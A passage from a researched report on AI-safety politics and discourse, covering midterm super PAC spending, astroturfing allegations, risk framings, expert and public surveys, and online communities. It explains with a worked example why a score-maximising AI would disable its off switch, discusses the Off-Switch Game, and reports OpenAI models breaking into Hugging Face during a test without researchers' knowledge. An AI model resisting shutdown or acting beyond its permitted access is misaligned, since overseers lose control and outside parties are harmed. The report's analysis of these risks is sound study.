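On this measure, the safety side spent about 15% more. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives higher post-election totals: more than $63 million for Public First, by its own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. The gap is similar, at about 17%.

The industry's backers put far more money into politics as a whole. *Dems made Big Tech a foil* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) reports that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz contributed $116 million, mainly to Republicans, and that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million. Some of this went to Leading the Future and some to other groups. Some of Leading the Future's spending is hard to trace. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises Sledge's finding that the network sent more than $30 million through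 newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog says breaks disclosure rules.

Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic together with OpenAI's leaders and Andreessen Horowitz's founders as one industry that has given over $180 million to buy influence. This is a fair complaint about money in politics, but it is less useful for explaining AI policy, since the two networks spent millions trying to defeat each other's candidates.

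### What the money bought

Their biggest fight was over Bores, who ran for Congress in New York. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost the Democratic primary in June by 39% to 35%. After OpenAI employees objected to the attack on Bores, Brockman withdrew a second planned gift of $25 million to Leading the Future.

Both networks claimed success in November. Public First supported 17 candidates for Congress and 10 won, including Wiener. Leading the Future supported 48 and at least 41 won. Its higher success rate shows little about its influence, because many of its candidates were in safe seats and would have won anyway.

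Winners also do not always do what their donors want. Leading the Future spent more than $2 million on ads for Byron Donalds, the next governor of Florida, who then backed state AI rules that its funders oppose. Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat and one of its main beneficiaries, has called for federal guardrails. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai, 2026) covers more than 300 online video ad campaigns. One ad praised McAdams because he "fought back against MAGA", while another called a Texas Republican a "MAGA warrior". Voters and candidates could learn little about AI policy from either slogan.

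Even with equal spending, opponents of regulation also have an advantage in Congress. A federal law needs majorities in both houses, usually 60 votes in the Senate, and the president's signature, so they have many chances to block it. Public opinion may partly offset this advantage. In NBC's exit poll, two-thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Many were angry about data centres, an issue LessWrong did little to raise, and politicians who promise tougher rules may be responding to these voters rather than to Public First.

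### Was Humans First a fake movement?

Some advocates have been less open about who backs them. A fair test for advocates on any side is whether the audience could find out who created and paid for the message, and whether the people delivering it believed it. The Future of Life Institute (2026) announced its ad campaign of up to $8 million under its own name, so the campaign passes the first part.

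Humans First launched in March 2026 and called itself a nonpartisan movement of everyday people. Two employees of the Center for AI Safety, Oliver Zhang and Arunim Agarwal, had incorporated it in California. The Dossier's *Astroturf and EA Dollars* accused effective altruists of creating the group to win conservative support for censoring AI. The article pointed out that the group's website did not mention Zhang or Agarwal, and that the Center had received more than $12 million from Coefficient Giving. Sacks shared the article in a post that received over 21 million views.

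In NBC News' *MAGA and progressives unite to push back on big AI*, Jeremy Ornstein, an organiser of Humans First, confirmed part of the story. He said that the Center had incubated the group and lent it money, which it would repay from donations. The Center denied that effective altruism was secretly behind the project, and wrote that the less influence the movement had on AI safety, the better. Joe Allen, a co-founder of the group who had worked with Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon, told NBC, "I have not been head-hunted and stooged."

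The Dossier then claimed NBC had acknowledged that the group's purpose was to make the movement's priorities more palatable to conservatives. In fact, NBC had attributed that claim to The Dossier's own writer, Jordan Schachtel. The Dossier also objected that the Tarbell Center pays the NBC reporter's salary. That tie is worth disclosing, but it doesn't show that NBC endorsed Schachtel's allegation.

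Transformer's *The Jan 6 organizer getting conservatives riled up about AI* supports The Dossier on one important point, that the Center was deliberately looking for conservative leaders. People at the Center asked their contacts who could lead the conservative half of the project, and one suggested Amy Kremer, who had helped to organise the rally before the attack on the Capitol in January 2021. Washington Examiner's *From effective altruists to MAGA* reports a broader charge by the Bull Moose Project, an America First group, that the movement hires Republican lobbyists as cover. Most lobbies, however, also hire people whom the governing party trusts.

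The claim that Kremer and Allen are puppets is unconvincing, however. Allen has long attacked transhumanism, the rationalists' starting point, and does not believe that AI will lead to collective ruin. Kremer said that she had not heard of effective altruism until recently. In April she became chair of a reorganised, openly conservative Humans First, and its progressive wing began to split off. More than 60 Trump allies then signed a Humans First letter calling for mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

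Humans First does badly on disclosure. It admitted the Center's role to NBC, but people who saw only the group's website would not have learned about that role. Kremer has since said the group has not repaid the loan, but would not say how large it is. The group does much better on sincerity, because its conservative leaders appear to believe what they say. The Dossier's charge of censorship is even weaker, because it rests on a prediction that safety rules would end up restricting opinions.

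### The meme accounts linked to Leading the Future

The other case involves Build American AI, a non-profit funded by the super PAC Leading the Future. Lorenz and Johnston's *A Pro-AI Super PAC’s Secret Meme Sockpuppets* linked the super PAC to several X accounts that attacked and parodied its opponents. One, "Doomers are dumb", appeared in July 2025, ten days after Build American AI filed its incorporation papers. In October, around the time the non-profit began campaigning, the account switched from ordinary jokes to AI. It argued with "Jonathan Doomer", who claimed to have quit his job to warn people about AI and had started posting about it on the same day as "Doomers are dumb".

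Some of the supposed doomer's posts were violent. Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the AI industry, describes one, posted two weeks before an attack on Sam Altman's property, that showed an assault rifle with the words "we don't call 911". If the same people ran both accounts, they were inventing an extremist they could use to discredit real critics.

Matching dates alone can't prove who controlled or paid for the accounts. Johnston is also not a neutral investigator, because he runs the Midas Project, a watchdog that campaigns against the industry's conduct. But Build American AI has used undisclosed persuasion before. Lorenz found that a marketing agency working for the group was offering influencers $5,000 per TikTok video to present Chinese AI as a threat. When Johnston reported that a contractor was using AI "journalists" to smear critics, Leading the Future said the contractor had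 acted without its knowledge and that it had ended the relationship. OpenAI says it has never funded either group and that Brockman gave his money personally.

Build American AI spent $500,000 to $600,000 on ads that helped it sign up more than 500,000 people, or roughly a dollar each, according to Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement*. Those people may well be real supporters who agree with the group, even though it paid to find them. Similarly, protesters who join a Humans First march may oppose a data centre without knowing anything about the Center for AI Safety.

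If Lorenz and Johnston are right, the meme accounts fail both parts of the test. Readers could not see who was behind them, and at least one account was pretending to hold the opposite view. This would be a worse deception than anything shown about Humans First, but the accounts' link to Leading the Future is less certain than the origins of Humans First, which its own organiser confirmed. Opponents of Leading the Future have already gone beyond the evidence, as The Dossier did with NBC. Lorenz and Johnston introduced the accounts as "linked" to the super PAC, but The Tech Oversight Project presented the funding as fact in its headline, *Leading the Future Funding False-Flag Calls for Violence, Zombie Preemption Reemerges*.

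## Which descriptions of AI risk came from the community, and did they change minds?

The community's work in companies and governments is based on a particular description of the problem, in which AI systems may become agents with their own goals and people may lose control of them. Researchers call such a description a frame because it emphasizes some causes, harms and remedies over others. This frame is older than the rationalists. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that thinking machines would soon outstrip people and that we should expect them to take control at some stage. The community developed remarks like this into detailed arguments, named them, and kept discussing them when few computer scientists would.

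### The machine that resists being switched off

Norbert Wiener described the central problem in his 1960 essay: a machine pursues the purpose its makers give it, which may not be the one they really want. He imagined a computer that plans a war by the rules of a game and wins on points while sacrificing the country it should defend. Tech Policy Press quotes his further warning that machines could "transcend some of the limitations of their designers".

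Bostrom's paperclip machine, which he described in 2003, is a more extreme version of Wiener's computer. The newer argument was that almost any goal could make a capable machine dangerous. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist who had spoken at the Singularity Institute's 2007 summit, made this argument in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Machines with different final goals would share some intermediate ones, such as gaining resources and staying switched on, because these help achieve almost any goal. Bostrom later called this "instrumental convergence".

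Suppose a machine scores 1 point if it finishes a task, and there is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off first. Its expected score is 0.9 if it leaves the switch alone. If it loses 0.02 points by disabling the switch, its expected score is 0.98. A machine with a score to maximise, knowledge of the switch and a way to disable it would therefore prefer the second option, even without a fear of death. Critics doubt that real systems maximise anything so single-mindedly.

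The argument also suggests a technical remedy. *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, studies a machine that is unsure what people want. Suppose the machine thinks its plan has a 60% chance of gaining them 1 point and a 40% chance of losing them 1 point. Going ahead regardless is worth 0.2 points on average. Letting people switch it off is worth 0.6 if they reliably stop bad plans and only bad plans. This advantage disappears once the machine is certain that it is right.

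Companies and legislators now address the danger of losing control of AI in their rules. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of September 2025 covers models that might interfere with people's ability to direct, modify or shut them down. California's SB 53 includes a model evading its developer's control in its definition of catastrophic risk, and the European Union's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Casar want to ban programs that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down.

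### The intelligence explosion

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, introduced the term "intelligence explosion" in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is an intellectual task, so a machine that surpassed people at all such tasks could design a better machine, which could design a better one still. Good thought people would probably build the first such machine before 2000. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) points out that he also attached a condition, that the machine remain sufficiently controllable. The novelist and mathematician Vernor Vinge made a similar forecast in 1993 under the name "the Singularity", which Yudkowsky's institute later used in its own name.

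The community's main addition was a claim about speed. In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky argued that an intelligence explosion could happen inside a single project, too fast for anyone to correct a mistake. Whether it would happen that fast depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose the first machine needs a year to design its successor. If each new machine needs half as long as the one before, ten generations take just under two years. If each needs 20% longer because the easy improvements have run out, ten generations take 26 years.

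The evidence doesn't yet show which case is closer to the truth. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* describes systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which can propose and test changes that make it better at changing itself, but says that such results do not demonstrate a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence. Researchers also disagree, according to an October 2026 survey of 103 AI researchers by the technology publication Cybernews, reported in Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. About 26% thought AI could already improve itself in this way, while 35% expected it to take three to 25 years.

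OpenAI adopted part of the idea in its Preparedness Framework of April 2025, which tracks "AI self-improvement" alongside cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons. The full phrase, "intelligence explosion", is still common closer to the community. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites Good's paper and two papers from autumn 2026 that use the phrase in their titles. One is from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began at Bostrom's institute, and the other is from the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs.

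### What p(doom) can and can't express

The term p(doom) came from the community. Its earliest known use is in a 2009 LessWrong comment by the programmer Tim Tyler, and it became widely known in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4. The habit of putting numbers on beliefs is much older. During the Second World War, Turing and Good scored how strongly each clue favoured one guess about a code over another.

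By September 2026 these estimates were headline news. After Coxon resigned from Anthropic, his colleague Evan Hubinger put the chance of extinction within a decade above 10%, and the Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) explained the figure to general readers. The table compares Hubinger's estimate with those of two other researchers, from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, and a median from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*.

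| Source | Estimate | Event | Period | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Ten years | None stated |
| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and DeepMind | About 50% | Extinction | None stated | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI (as reported) | 70% | Extinction | Three years | No regulation or coordinated slowdown |
| Median expert, Forecasting Research Institute | 10% | AI catastrophe that kills over a tenth of people | To 2100 | AI advances rapidly by 2030 |

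These percentages can't be compared directly because they cover different periods. If the yearly risk never changed, a 10% chance over ten years would become 54% by 2100, and a 70% chance over three years would become 98% over ten. A headline that gives only the percentage leaves out the period it covers.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, makes the more basic objection in Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that scientific claims must be open to disproof, and she compares claims that are not to religious arguments. Even Geoffrey Hinton, who called 10% within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate", added that nobody knows how to estimate the probability, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

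A p(doom) is a useful summary of someone's beliefs, but it is not a measurement. The steps in the argument behind it are easier to test. Researchers can check whether a model tries to avoid shutdown, and biologists can say how hard it would be to make a virus. Eric Xing, a computer scientist who also has a doctorate in microbiology, told Scripps News that an AI's attempt to build a deadly virus would probably fail, because sequence, temperature and ordering all have to be right.

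### What the frame leaves out

When a description of AI risk makes the machine the main actor, the natural remedies are to design it better or delay building it. Questions about who owns AI, who profits from it and whom it already harms get less attention. People who fear extinction may also see little need to ask "safety for whom?", because extinction would affect everyone. Tech Policy Press finds that question behind Kamala Harris's remark about deepfakes.

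AI ethics begins with that question. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The error rate reached 35% for darker-skinned women but stayed below 1% for lighter-skinned men. Researchers can measure this kind of harm, name the company responsible and check whether the next version is better. Such tests are less useful for judging systems with abilities that nobody has built yet. Ethics research can also have gaps. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* argues that neither talk of extinction nor the usual list of immediate harms adequately covers what AI may do to poorer countries.

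Atoosa Kasirzadeh, the philosopher who co-wrote the two reviews of safety research, offers a third description. Her paper *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* separates "decisive" risk, in which a very capable system causes a sudden catastrophe, from "accumulative" risk, in which manipulation, surveillance, cyberattacks and economic disruption weaken societies over years until they collapse from a shock they could once have survived. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) had also argued that harms from existing systems could make other existential risks worse. If this is right, someone who fears extinction has a reason to care about misinformation. The weak point of the accumulative account is the step from weakened societies to collapse, because societies have often survived several serious harms at once.

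Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, reject the idea of AI as a new kind of being. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they compare it to electricity, which took decades to change the world because businesses had to reorganise around it. They think a system that took its orders as literally as the paperclip machine would fail at small tasks long before anyone gave it power over large ones. They would rather make society better able to withstand accidents and misuse than restrict AI to a few trusted developers.

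Their argument assumes that people notice failures while they are still small. Events in the summer of 2026 gave evidence for and against this assumption. According to a Greek version of a Bloomberg article on Insider.gr, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the researchers running the test, which is a worrying failure of supervision. But people did find out, investigated and published what had gone wrong, much as they do after an aeroplane accident.

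### What should "AI safety" mean?

How AI risk is framed also affects which researchers count as safety experts. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) compare three definitions of the field. The Safety Conception covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI systems. The Catastrophic Conception covers only, or mainly, work on disasters from future systems. The Engineering Conception covers work that applies the methods of safety engineering, such as identifying hazards and estimating their likelihood.

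| Research | Safety Conception | Catastrophic Conception | Engineering Conception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing racial bias in a hiring system | Included | Marginal or excluded | Included if it uses engineering methods |
| Theory of instrumental convergence | Included | Included | Excluded |
| Licensing rules for powerful models | Included | Included if aimed at catastrophe | Excluded |
| Who has the right to govern with AI | Mostly excluded | Mostly excluded | Excluded |

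Harding and Kirk-Giannini find that many researchers endorse the broad definition of AI safety when asked but use the one focused on catastrophic risk in practice. The Alignment Forum's stated reason for existing, for example, is that misaligned AI may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue for the broad definition because it explains why such varied research belongs to one field and because it should reduce harm. Under that definition, officials who want advice on "AI safety" would also hear from people who study bias and privacy.

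Their case for inviting both groups is strong, but a shared name wouldn't help a funder decide how to divide money between a proven harm to thousands of people and an uncertain threat to billions. Someone who thinks extinction is likely would still spend most of the budget on preventing it. A broad definition may even hide that disagreement, since two people could both support "more safety research" and mean different things. Saying which harms a project addresses would avoid much of the confusion.

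### The TESCREAL critique

Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres make a much harsher criticism in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), where they argue that a group of related ideologies drives the race to build AGI. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres trace these ideologies to twentieth-century eugenics, the movement to "improve" humanity by controlling who has children. They say that eugenic attitudes survive in the AGI movement, and that the movement uses the language of safety to avoid accountability while it centralises power. They also argue that nobody can properly test a machine intended to do everything, and want researchers to build systems for defined tasks instead.

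Some of the history behind the TESCREAL theory is sound. The rationalists did grow out of transhumanist mailing lists, and the biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was also president of Britain's Eugenics Society. Critics dispute the conclusions the theory draws from this history. James Hughes and Eli Sennesh (2023) called it a conspiracy theory and pointed to transhumanism's left-wing traditions. Brennan argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label lumps together people who believe very different things. It can cover both investors who want to build AGI quickly and campaigners who want to ban it. Talking Points Memo uses its own narrower label, the "REL nexus", for rationalists, effective altruists and longtermists.

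The origins of an idea also don't show whether it is true. Wiener worried about losing control of machines before the Extropians list existed, and a reader who despises eugenics can accept his argument. The point about testing is probably the most useful part of the critique. It doesn't depend on the history, and many rationalists would agree with it.

### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

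Many critics who do not use the TESCREAL label also worry that talk of extinction distracts from current harms. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". A House of Lords committee said much the same to British policymakers. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions two claims in one version of this argument, that talk of extinction increases hype and investment and that the hype then draws attention away from current harms. On the first, the paper replies that ChatGPT could have caused the investment, which then caused the talk of extinction. On the second, it replies that extra investment does not necessarily stop anyone from addressing bias.

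*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) is the best direct test. It reports three experiments conducted in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines about AI as an existential threat, others read five about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how serious they would be.

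As one would expect, the extinction headlines raised people's belief that AI could cause existential harm, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. Belief that AI could cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 and 0.12 points respectively, although the second increase was not significant after correction for the number of tests. In every group of the third experiment, people thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones.

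One result in the second experiment favoured the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the drop narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.051). Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and with that many tests, three or four would look significant at the usual 5% level by chance alone. In the larger third experiment, the estimated effect was slightly positive.

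This is good evidence that reading about extinction does not make people dismiss bias or job losses, at least not immediately. *worries about ai are usually complements not substitutes*, a LessWrong post, cites it against the distraction charge. But participants can rate both kinds of harm highly, while senators have limited time and foundations have limited budgets. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the experiments leave open what happens to institutions' agendas, funding and regulation. The record on institutions is mixed. Biden's executive order covered both civil rights and biosecurity, while Coefficient's AI budget goes overwhelmingly to the risks its donors fear most. A fair test would have to estimate how much those donors would otherwise have spent on AI ethics, which may be very little.

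### How many AI experts know the arguments?

People can work in AI for years without encountering the community's ideas. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) surveyed 111 experts, about two-thirds of them academics. The table shows how well they knew four AI safety ideas. "Scalable oversight" means supervising systems more capable than their supervisor, and "coherent extrapolated volition" is Yudkowsky's proposal that AI should do what humanity would want if it were wiser and better informed.

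| Concept | Had never heard of it, or only heard of it | Knew it well or fairly well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Field's detailed results show that only 21% of the experts knew instrumental convergence well or fairly well, though the abstract gives this as the share who had heard of it. Many also knew little about some ordinary machine learning topics: 41% had at most heard of Markov random fields, which are standard in university courses.

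Field suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity. Experts who knew about instrumental convergence were less likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risk, but the correlation was only −0.23, which accounts for about 5% of the variation in answers. People who already worry about AI may also be more inclined to read about it. Only about one in ten of those invited replied, and most of the safety researchers came from the fellowship that funded the study.

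Experts can agree with a description of AI risk without knowing the vocabulary for it. About half of the experts agreed that advanced AI would develop a drive to preserve itself, though most barely knew the term for that idea. Most (77%) also thought technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

Field also tested whether a short text could change participants' opinions. Each participant read one of four texts, including an explanation of alignment by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, a dramatic forecast by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, and a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Opinions barely changed, whichever text people read. Only 87 people remained at that stage, so the study could have missed a modest effect, but it found no evidence that brief exposure to the community's arguments changes experts' minds.

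### What AI researchers think of extinction

The largest surveys come from AI Impacts, a research group long associated with MIRI. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covered 2,778 researchers. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the group ran its latest survey in December 2024 but did not publish it until September 2026. It invited 19,874 people who had published at leading venues and analysed 1,580 responses. The median estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18%.

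The doubling of the median may reflect only a small change in people's answers. People tend to answer in round numbers, and 51% of the 1,489 who answered some version of the question gave at least 10%. If about fifteen of them had chosen a lower figure, the median would have fallen below 10%. In 2023, the median was already either 5% or 10%, depending on the question's wording, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*.

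Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American association for AI research, declined to take part in the 2023 survey. He told Scientific American (*AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*) that many questions took the "AI-doomer" perspective. If others refused for the same reason, the results would exaggerate concern. AI Impacts replies that it randomly assigns people different wordings and gets similar answers. That addresses the effect of wording, but not the possible bias from people declining to take part.

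Researchers' answers also depend on whether the survey mentions extinction. In the AI Impacts survey, 83% were substantially or extremely concerned about AI-assisted false information, while 46% were that concerned about powerful AI with badly chosen goals. Portfolio cites another study of more than 4,000 AI researchers, in which only 3% named existential risk as their main concern when answering in their own words. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts chose their three greatest worries for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, followed by the centralisation of power with 24%.

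Many researchers therefore take the community's worst case seriously without making it their priority. People at the centre of the community are more worried. In February 2026, 59 leaders and thinkers in the field of existential risk gave a median probability of 25% for extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100. Researchers also disagree about what to do. In the AI Impacts survey, 34% wanted AI to develop faster, 34% wanted it slower, and 29% were happy with the current pace.

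The 10% figure has now spread well beyond the people who gave it. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 AI models from 33 developers the survey's question. Kauk warns that the models' answers are not independent judgements and probably echo their training data, including published surveys of experts. Someone who asks a chatbot for a second opinion on p(doom) may therefore get an answer based on those same surveys.

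### What the public thinks

Many Americans feared that AI would destroy humanity even before the incidents of 2026. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) cites a YouGov survey from October 2025 in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought this somewhat or very likely. Another poll followed in mid-September 2026, days after Coxon's resignation. irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, a Ukrainian report, says that Politico commissioned it from the British research company Public First. More than 2,000 people answered in each of six countries. Between 55% and 65% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 12% on average thought it almost certain. Dima's *Cursa pentru AI începe să sperie. Se cere o pauză* (2026) puts the American share at close to two-thirds.

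The difference between 53% in the first poll and nearly two-thirds in the second, a year later, doesn't measure how much Americans' fear changed, because the second question was easier to agree with. A person can see a "moderate risk" of something they consider unlikely.

Support for action also depends on what pollsters ask. In the Politico poll, 45% to 51% of respondents in each country preferred to pause the development of more powerful AI, and 31% to 40% preferred to continue. Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found stronger support among likely American voters for the Sanders and Casar proposal, with 68% in favour and 25% against. The proposed pause would last only until a new regulator had set rules, which may have made it more attractive. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

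### Persuasion or events?

The timing suggests that changes in AI systems did more than new arguments to spread the community's fears. In the 2022 AI Impacts survey, researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2059. In the 2023 survey, that date moved up to 2047. This was the largest shift in the series, and it came just after ChatGPT appeared, when forum members had already been making their case for more than a decade. Insider.gr describes a similar pattern in public debate, where the "doomers" seemed to be losing the argument for most of the two years before summer 2026, even after Yudkowsky and Soares published their book, until companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations.

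Films and novels had also prepared people to believe that machines might turn against humans. Experts interviewed for *Expert views about missing AI narratives* traced the dominant stories about AI to Hollywood and science fiction, which reach far more people than LessWrong. Germans and Spaniards who see a moderate risk of extinction from AI may never have heard of the forum.

But people still have to decide what an event means. The Los Angeles Times described the Hugging Face break-in as partly what "AI doomers have worried about for a long time". Someone trained in AI ethics could describe the same break-in as a company's failure to secure its own test, and ask who should compensate the victim. Both descriptions fit the facts, but the first leads towards alignment research or a pause, and the second towards liability and outside inspection. The community had spent years preparing the first,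 and the insiders journalists quoted that September, such as Coxon and Hubinger, already used it.

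## Which other online communities shape the debate?

Most online argument about AI takes place away from LessWrong and its related forums. Investors and researchers argue on X, programmers share models and code on Discord and GitHub, and some young people first hear from a YouTube video that AI could kill everyone. People and ideas move between these places, but a claim that is well received in one may be dismissed in another.

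### Five camps on X

In *AI discourse analyzed (we looked at essays, Twitter, Bluesky, Truth Social)*, Brooks and Dupuis (2025) mapped part of the discussion on X. Brooks picked about 50 accounts that he thought focused on high-quality discussion of AI. He looked at whom they followed, then at whom those people followed, and ranked everyone with a version of PageRank. He used a language model to score up to 1,000 posts from each account for relevance to AI, which kept out people who were merely popular.

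Brooks removed organisations and anyone with more than 300,000 followers. He collected about 400,000 posts written since March 2023 from the top 740 or so accounts. He used AI to summarise each account's views and sorted the summaries into five clusters.

| Cluster | What its members think | What they want |
|---|---|---|
| Pragmatic Safety Establishment | AGI is 5 to 10 years away and could be catastrophic, but good engineering and institutions can make it safe | Tests for dangerous capabilities, outside audits, company safety policies |
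| High P(doom)ers | Superintelligence kills everyone by default | An international moratorium |
| Frontier Capability Maximizers | More computing power and data will lead to AGI, and responsible developers should get there first | Huge data centres and quick product releases |
| Open Source Democratizers | A few closed labs should not control AI | Openly released models, and rules for particular uses instead of the technology |
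| Paradigm Skeptics | Language models will not lead to AGI but already harm people | Rigorous testing and accountability for present harms |

The top two clusters share the rationalists' basic worry but disagree about whether anyone can build AGI safely. The bottom cluster combines two opinions that don't have to go together. Someone can expect language models to become extremely capable and still think bias is the more urgent problem.

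### What the map leaves out

Brooks set out to map an "in-group", and his method suits that purpose. It can't show how many people on X hold each view, because the starting accounts affect who else appears. Suppose X had two equally large groups, and 90% of the accounts each member followed were in their own group. If all 50 starting accounts came from one group, that group would supply 90% of the accounts found in the first round, 82% in the second and about 76% in the third. Brooks's starting list may have been much more balanced. But he wants to help organisations aligned with EA, and an open-model developer or an ethics scholar would probably have started with different people.

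Brooks's cap on followers excludes the accounts that most people on X see, including those of Musk, Altman and Andreessen. He thought such accounts were too popular to reveal much about a specialist network, which is reasonable. But a small minority of users receives most of the attention on X, so a map of who shapes public opinion would have to include these accounts.

Other researchers have selected posts without first choosing whom to study. Zhang's *Twitter dreams of AI* uses about 900,000 tweets from 2021 that contained the words "artificial intelligence". This method finds people whom no specialist follows, but it misses anyone who only writes "AI". It also gives a tweet that nobody read the same weight as one that millions saw. Stanusch and Rogers's *How AI is imagined by industry during the Sam Altman controversy* (2026) selects posts by event, and covers what people wrote on X and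 LinkedIn when OpenAI fired and rehired its chief executive.

### Bluesky and Truth Social

To study people outside the AI safety world, Dupuis compared Bluesky, whose users lean left, with Truth Social, whose users lean right. Each has about two million daily users. Dupuis and another researcher gathered roughly 500,000 posts from Bluesky and 70,000 from Truth Social by searching for AI-related words. GPT-5 then extracted about 34,000 claims from 10,000 posts per platform, and Dupuis looked for topics that both sides discussed.

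Bluesky users mostly dismissed AI as hype and ridiculed fears of superintelligence. Many treated any use of AI as a moral failing. Opinion on Truth Social was more varied. Dupuis found some users there citing Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo's team in good faith, while Bluesky users responded to the same people only with hate. Users of both platforms distrusted technology billionaires and feared surveillance and deepfakes.

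How negative each platform is remains unclear. According to the text, 64% of Bluesky's claims were "very negative", compared with 15% on Truth Social. A reader, Jonny Spicer, objected that the chart above it seemed to show 64% of Bluesky's claims as somewhat negative and 15% as very negative, with Truth Social having the larger share of very negative claims. If he is right, the comparison in the text is wrong, although 79% of Bluesky's claims were negative to some degree.

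Dupuis called this a good point and described the work as "fairly low-effort and exploratory". He was much more confident that Bluesky had almost no positive posts about AI, since he had struggled to find any by hand. GPT-5 also sometimes took jokes and sarcasm literally. Because many users of both sites left Twitter for political reasons, they may be angrier than other people who vote the same way.

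### Accelerationists, developers and ethics scholars

Many accelerationists on X use the label "e/acc", short for effective accelerationism, a play on effective altruism. They reach people through jokes, slogans and attacks on "doomers", and rich sympathisers such as Andreessen can also pay for political campaigns. They overlap with Brooks's Frontier Capability Maximizers, but many people in that cluster take safety seriously as an engineering problem.

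Open-model developers persuade people by releasing working models and code. They talk on Discord and publish code on GitHub, where other programmers can copy and improve it. EleutherAI, for example, began on a Discord server in 2020 and later released some of the first large open language models. One of its founders, Connor Leahy, became a prominent campaigner against the race to build AGI. Because a released model is hard to take back, these developers can also limit what governments are able to do without first winning the policy debate.

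AI ethics scholars often start from a documented harm, such as Buolamwini and Gebru's finding about gender-recognition software. That finding fits easily into a short post, and readers can check it. Such arguments were on social media well before ChatGPT; *Mapping AI ethics narratives* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) covers Twitter posts going back to 2015.

Newsletters and blogs connect these audiences. Brooks counted which websites people linked to most often in discussions of AI on the forums, X and Substack. OpenAI's site ranked first, followed by Hugging Face. Seven of the top thirty were personal sites or blogs by one or two people, including Mowshowitz's newsletter, Gwern's site and both of Alexander's blogs. Rationalist writers are likely to do well in a count that includes LessWrong, so it is weak evidence of what everyone else reads.

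### Protest groups

PauseAI wants to halt the development of the most capable models. According to Goldman's *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026), Joep Meindertsma founded it in the Dutch city of Utrecht in May 2023. An open letter published two months earlier by the Future of Life Institute inspired its name, and the institute is now its largest single funder. Elmore's PauseAI US is a separate organisation.

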